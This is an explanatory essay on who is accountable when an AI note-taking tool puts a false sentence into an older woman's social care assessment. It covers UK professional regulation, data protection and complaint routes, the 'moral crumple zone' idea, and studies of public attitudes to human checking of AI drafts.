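If a system waits for a social worker's decision before it acts, she can stop a mistake, but the council can also blame her if she doesn't. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she could have done about the mistake and on what other people did before and after her decision.

Suppose the 82-year-old woman who had a fall is called Mrs Ellis. In March she tells a social worker that she can manage the stairs if her daughter is there. The AI tool's draft wrongly states that she "manages the stairs independently". The social worker has four minutes before her next visit. She reads the draft, corrects a misspelt name and approves it. After 30 days the tool deletes the recording and the transcript. In June a funding panel reads the assessment and refuses Mrs Ellis help with getting upstairs to bed.

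### Who could be responsible for the false sentence?

The social worker answers to her professional regulator, Social Work England, which requires social workers to keep accurate records and to be accountable for their practice. Blackmore (2026), one of its executive directors, applied this to AI in conference slides, stating that social workers are responsible for the accuracy and reliability of their case recordings and for how they use AI. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, Islington Council tells staff that there is no statutory guidance on AI but that the professional standards still apply.

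Social Work England's *Communicating online*, updated in May 2026, doesn't mention AI, but it treats the use of a case management system as online communication and makes social workers responsible for what they communicate, even if they are relaying someone else's content. Pasting an AI draft into the council's system is very similar to relaying someone else's content. If Mrs Ellis complained, the regulator would first consider whether there were reasonable grounds to investigate the social worker's fitness to practise. Missing one sentence would probably not be enough, but routinely approving drafts without reading them might be.

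Social workers in Scotland register with the Scottish Social Services Council. Stephen Morgan of Dumfries and Galloway cited its code at the CELCIS webinar when he explained why staff must edit and take responsibility for every note. The Scottish regulator also has a code for employers, whereas Social Work England's standards apply only to individuals. The magazine of the British Association of Social Workers, the professional body, covered the Ada Lovelace Institute's findings under a headline about social workers being at risk of legal action.

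The council could also discipline or dismiss the social worker. If she claimed unfair dismissal, an employment tribunal would ask whether the council had acted reasonably, so the four minutes and her training would both matter. Blackmore's slides report that 86% of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI in practice.

The manager who signed off the assessment could hardly have spotted the false sentence, but she may have set the caseload that left four minutes for the check. If she is a registered social worker, the same professional standards apply to her. But finding a signature on a record is much easier than showing that a caseload caused an error.

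Mrs Ellis's legal claims are mostly against the council. Because the council decides why and how to use her information, it is the "controller" under the UK GDPR and must take reasonable steps to keep the information accurate. If a breach of data protection law harms her, she can seek compensation, including for distress. The council could escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible, but blaming its own employee would not prove that. The council is also responsible for the funding decision, whoever wrote the note.

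If Mrs Ellis fell on the stairs, she might also sue for negligence. Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work, but she would have to show that somebody owed her a duty of care. English courts don't assume that a council owes one just because it is carrying out social services functions.

The supplier's contract is with the council, so Mrs Ellis can't normally sue under it. In data protection law, a supplier that handles information on the council's instructions is a "processor". It is liable to her only if it broke the rules for processors or acted outside its instructions, and a summary with one false sentence might involve neither. The council could claim against the supplier if the contract promised a level of accuracy. But suppliers tend to describe their output as something for a professional to check. In Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers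 using AI?*, Beam, which makes Magic Notes, calls its summaries "a first draft". This honest description would also help the company if a council complained about an error.

The developer of the underlying language model is one contract further away. When Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, examined Magic Notes, the tool mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Google's Gemini and other models for some councils. Parker points out that Britain doesn't regulate such models at source, so frontline professionals may be taking on risks they can't assess. From 9 December 2026, EU countries are due to apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product. The rules let an injured person claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but British claimants won't benefit from them.

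Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the webinar that it was unclear who was accountable when an AI error led to a wrong care decision. He asked whether social workers should be held responsible for choices that technology companies make in Silicon Valley. In Mrs Ellis's case, the false sentence came from the developer's model and the supplier's product, but the social worker is the person most likely to be penalised personally.

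### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in the social worker's position to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, though she barely controlled it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or by design.

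One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many people blamed the operators. A council's approval log can mislead in the same way, because it shows that the social worker clicked "approve" but not that she compared the draft with the conversation.

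In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The case fits Elish's description, though the driver chose to look at the phone.

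A social worker can end up in the crumple zone without being nearly so careless. Suppose the tool puts a serious false statement in 2% of its drafts. She files 460 notes a year and catches four out of five of these errors, an impressive rate. She will still file about two false notes a year, with an 84% chance of filing at least one. If the council treated every such note as misconduct, it would have to discipline most of its social workers within a year, without making the tool any more accurate.

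CASCAIDr, which advises on adult social care law, says accountability is "drifting downwards" to tired and under-trained social workers without the support to match. According to its summary, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators and councils to set out lines of accountability that extend beyond the individual worker.

LOTI, the London councils' technology organisation, also suggested when it began its research on the human in the loop that it may be unfair to hold frontline staff liable for checking AI systems. It asked who would be liable if the check failed, and left the question for the research to answer. It also warned that nobody can hold an officer to expectations the council has never defined. A council that wants to discipline an officer for a poor check therefore needs to have told her what a good one involves.

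### Why the professional should still answer for her check

There are still good reasons to hold the social worker responsible. She is the only person in the process who heard Mrs Ellis mention her daughter, so if she doesn't answer for the sentence about the stairs, nobody else is likely to notice it. There is also some evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer for their decisions. LOTI adds that a human, unlike a language model, can be held accountable for a mistake.

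Responsibility also gives the social worker some power. Because she must answer for every record, she has grounds to refuse a tool that keeps dropping conditions, or to refuse to file notes she hasn't had time to check. Social Work England supports her in its standards, where it expects social workers to challenge practices and systems where necessary. If the council took over all the responsibility, it could more easily tell her to approve the drafts and move on.

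In June 2025 the High Court in England dealt with a similar problem among lawyers. It considered two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist, one of them in a housing claim against Haringey council. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. They also called on the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, rather than leaving the whole duty with individuals. A lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a judgment exists, but the social worker has nothing so definite to consult once the recording has gone.

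It would be fair to hold her responsible for the checks she had the time, information and authority to make. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control. If she had an hour and the transcript but didn't check it, the missed error is largely her fault. If she had four minutes because her manager had added two visits to her day, it is largely the council's fault. If the supplier knew that an update had made the tool drop conditions but told nobody, the supplier should take much of the blame.

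None of this would change Mrs Ellis's position, because the council would owe her a correct record in every version. It would help the council decide whom to discipline and what to fix, but the council would first need to know the social worker's caseload, whether she could open the transcript, and how long she had the draft on her screen.

The profession hasn't settled these questions. Social Work Today reported that both research reviews Social Work England commissioned in 2025 raised questions about who should be accountable for AI outputs. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) describes a roundtable in May 2026 with the regulators from the other UK nations, the British Association of Social Workers, academics and people with lived experience. Participants discussed whether guidance could stop problems with AI from becoming fitness to practise cases. Some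 preferred broad principles, because detailed guidance would soon be out of date.

The participants also debated whether prescriptive guidance might contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. That concern seems misplaced. A rule requiring social workers to compare every assessment with its transcript, for example, would make clear what they had to answer for and how much time their employers had to give them. But following the rule would cost money, which the regulator can't make councils provide.

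### How could Mrs Ellis find the error?

Mrs Ellis needs the council to correct the record and take the decision again, because punishing the social worker would not help her get upstairs. Before she can ask for this, she has to find out that the sentence is in the record.

Data protection law requires the council to tell Mrs Ellis how it uses her information, so the social worker should have explained the recording at the start of the visit. But no British rule specifically requires a council to label a care record as AI-drafted, so the panel in June may have had no more reason than she did to suspect the sentence. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI-drafted records to be clearly identifiable. A label would make the panel more careful, but it would not show which sentences to doubt.

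Mrs Ellis's consent to the recording protects her less than it may seem. Morgan said his staff give families the option to refuse and offer to turn the tool off part-way through a conversation. For meetings on council premises, such as a child's planning meeting, staff inform people instead of asking them, because the council can legally record as part of its public task. Parents and carers have sometimes refused. Morgan thinks children may be more likely to go along with recording because of the imbalance of power, and Mrs Ellis may feel the same pressure because she depends on the visit for her care.

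Social workers told Bruff's team that asking for consent could seem redundant in a crisis, and that meaningful consent was a grey area for people with cognitive difficulties. Beam leaves the professional to judge whether someone can consent. If a recording isn't appropriate, many social workers dictate their notes to the tool after the visit. This respects the person's wishes but leaves no recording of what they said. Agreeing to be recorded also doesn't mean agreeing with what the tool later writes.

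Her best chance to find the error is when she receives the assessment. Under the Care Act 2014, English councils must give people a written record of their needs assessment. She can see that the sentence about the stairs is wrong without knowing that AI wrote it. If the record arrives within a week or two, she can ring the social worker while they both remember the visit. But one false sentence in a long form is easy to overlook, particularly for someone who is ill or has poor eyesight. The council must arrange an independent advocate if she would have substantial difficulty taking part and has nobody suitable to help her.

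She can also ask for the transcript and the recording. The council normally has a month to reply, or longer if the request is complicated. It can withhold social work records if disclosing them would be likely to cause someone serious harm, though this exception matters more in child protection cases than in a dispute like hers.

A recording that the supplier deletes after 30 days may be gone before the council answers the request. The ICO has long accepted that an organisation can supply what it holds when it replies, even if routine deletion has removed something since the request, but the organisation must not delete anything to avoid handing it over. Article 18 of the UK GDPR lets a person ask an organisation to keep information she needs for a legal claim, even if the organisation no longer needs it. Few people know about this right, and by June it is too late for Mrs Ellis to use it.

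Dumfries and Galloway has a standard limit of 90 days for keeping recordings, and can ask Beam to delete one as soon as staff have finished the note. Even 90 days might not have covered the gap between a visit in March and a decision in June. But an hour's recording in somebody's home may include her medical history and an argument with her son, which is a good reason to delete it. Some of Nesta's participants liked the 30-day limit, while several groups wanted recordings kept for longer in case people needed them as evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to start the 30 days when the person receives the note, and to pause the count if she disputes anything in it.

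### Can she get the record and the decision changed?

The UK GDPR gives Mrs Ellis the right to have inaccurate information corrected. She can ask the council to restrict its use of the disputed information while it investigates. If the council agrees with her, it must tell anyone it sent the information to, such as a home care agency, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This matters because by June the sentence may be in the panel's papers, the care plan and a hospital referral.

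Without the audio, the strength of her case depends on the kind of statement she disputes. An occupational therapist can watch her climb the stairs, and her daughter can describe what happens on a bad night. But if the note had included a statement that Mrs Ellis said she was afraid of her daughter, nobody could test that by visiting the house. The council might leave the statement in place and record that she disagrees. It might do the same if it regards the statement as the social worker's professional opinion, since an opinion isn't inaccurate just because someone disagrees with it.

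If the council refuses to change anything, she can complain to it and then, for free, to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. Needs assessments are already the largest single source of complaints to the Ombudsman, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab's article *Person-Centred Process*. The Ombudsman can recommend an apology, a payment or a new assessment, and councils nearly always comply, though it can't force them to. It looks for fault in how a council reached its decision, and can't replace a decision merely because it would have made a different one. Scotland's ombudsman can consider the professional judgement itself in social work cases.

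People normally have 12 months to complain to the English Ombudsman, so a complaint made well within the deadline can still arrive long after the recording has gone. Mrs Ellis could complain to the ICO about the inaccurate information, or to Social Work England about the social worker, but neither can give her help with the stairs.

Her right to human review is also limited. The right to human intervention in Article 22C does not apply, because the panel made the decision. She can ask the council to reassess her or to reconsider. But if the second official reads the same file, he will probably reach the same answer, since the false sentence will seem as plausible to him as it did to the panel. She should ask for a visit instead, or at least a telephone call to her and her daughter.

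She cannot appeal to a tribunal. The Care Act lets ministers create an appeals system for decisions like this one, but they have not done so. That leaves judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the decision was lawful. She must apply promptly, and within three months at most, needs the court's permission, and may have to pay costs if she loses.

A judge can set aside a decision based on a mistake of fact if it meets four conditions, which the Court of Appeal set out in a 2004 asylum case, *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The mistake must concern an existing fact, the true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the person must not be responsible for the mistake, and the mistake must have played a material part in the decision. Mrs Ellis could probably meet all four with an occupational therapist's report. Someone who disputes an account of what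 she said in the conversation would struggle with the second condition if the recording no longer exists. Even a successful claimant usually gets only a fresh decision, and the council may lawfully refuse her again for a better reason.

### What do people expect of the check?

Mrs Ellis might have been content with the process in March, when she heard that a social worker would check the draft. Meers, Leishman and colleagues tested how much such a check matters to carers in England (*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, 2026). They recruited 1,127 carers through an online panel and excluded 25 who failed an attention check. About half of the remaining 1,102 cared for someone who had had a needs assessment.

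Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an assessment at home. The researchers randomly assigned each carer one of three endings: typed notes, an AI summary that the social worker checked, or an AI summary that she used "without manually checking its accuracy against the recording". Meers told the CELCIS webinar that the third version made no reference to a check, but the wording shown to carers made explicit that she had not done one.

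The carers then rated the fairness of the process in nine ways. The table shows five of these ratings, each as the percentage of carers who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
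| Dealt with Alex as an individual | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Carers' average ratings of checked AI notes did not differ significantly from their ratings of typed notes on six of the nine measures, including information, transparency and control. They rated checked notes lower than typed notes on privacy, treating Alex as a person, and collecting only necessary information. They rated unchecked AI notes lower than checked ones on every measure except collecting only necessary information.

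Meers and colleagues conclude that human oversight is pivotal to people's sense of fairness. Their results support this, but the sample was not representative of the public. The third ending also describes a social worker who neglects her job, and carers might have disapproved just as strongly if she had relied on typed notes without rereading them. No group read that version, so the experiment can't separate carers' dislike of unchecked AI from their dislike of carelessness.

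In September and October 2025, Nesta held 18 sessions on Magic Notes with 137 people, including 36 who were receiving social care. Participants learned about the tool, discussed its risks, then voted. Among the general public, 83% felt positive about social workers using it, and 74% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Only 13% were satisfied with the current social care process, so many may have compared the tool with a service they already disliked.

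Nesta reports that 89% considered human oversight a necessary safeguard. The figure is the share of 100 people who included it when choosing up to three safety measures that mattered most to them from a list of seven. It shows how highly they valued oversight, but not how much checking they would consider enough.

Neither study measured whether a check finds errors. The carers in the experiment read that the social worker had reviewed the summary to make sure it was accurate, and nothing in the story suggested that she had missed anything. They would have given the same ratings however many errors real reviewers catch. A council could therefore win the public's confidence with a four-minute check, and keep it unless people like Mrs Ellis discover what the check missed.

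Nesta's participants saw this danger. One asked whether social workers overworked enough to need the tool were "actually going to check the notes". Several groups expected complacency to grow and wanted random spot checks or independent audits. Beam replied that social workers can verify each part of a summary because it links to the original audio and transcript. The links are useful, but they can't settle a dispute after the council has deleted the audio and transcript.

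People in both studies also wanted the person being assessed to help with the checking. Some carers told Meers and colleagues that Alex should receive the summary and be able to correct it. The groups receiving care asked Nesta for something similar, and one participant complained that notes already left a lot out. Beam says it is exploring a secure website where residents could review their notes. If Mrs Ellis had been able to use one in March, she could have challenged the sentence about the stairs while the recording still existed.
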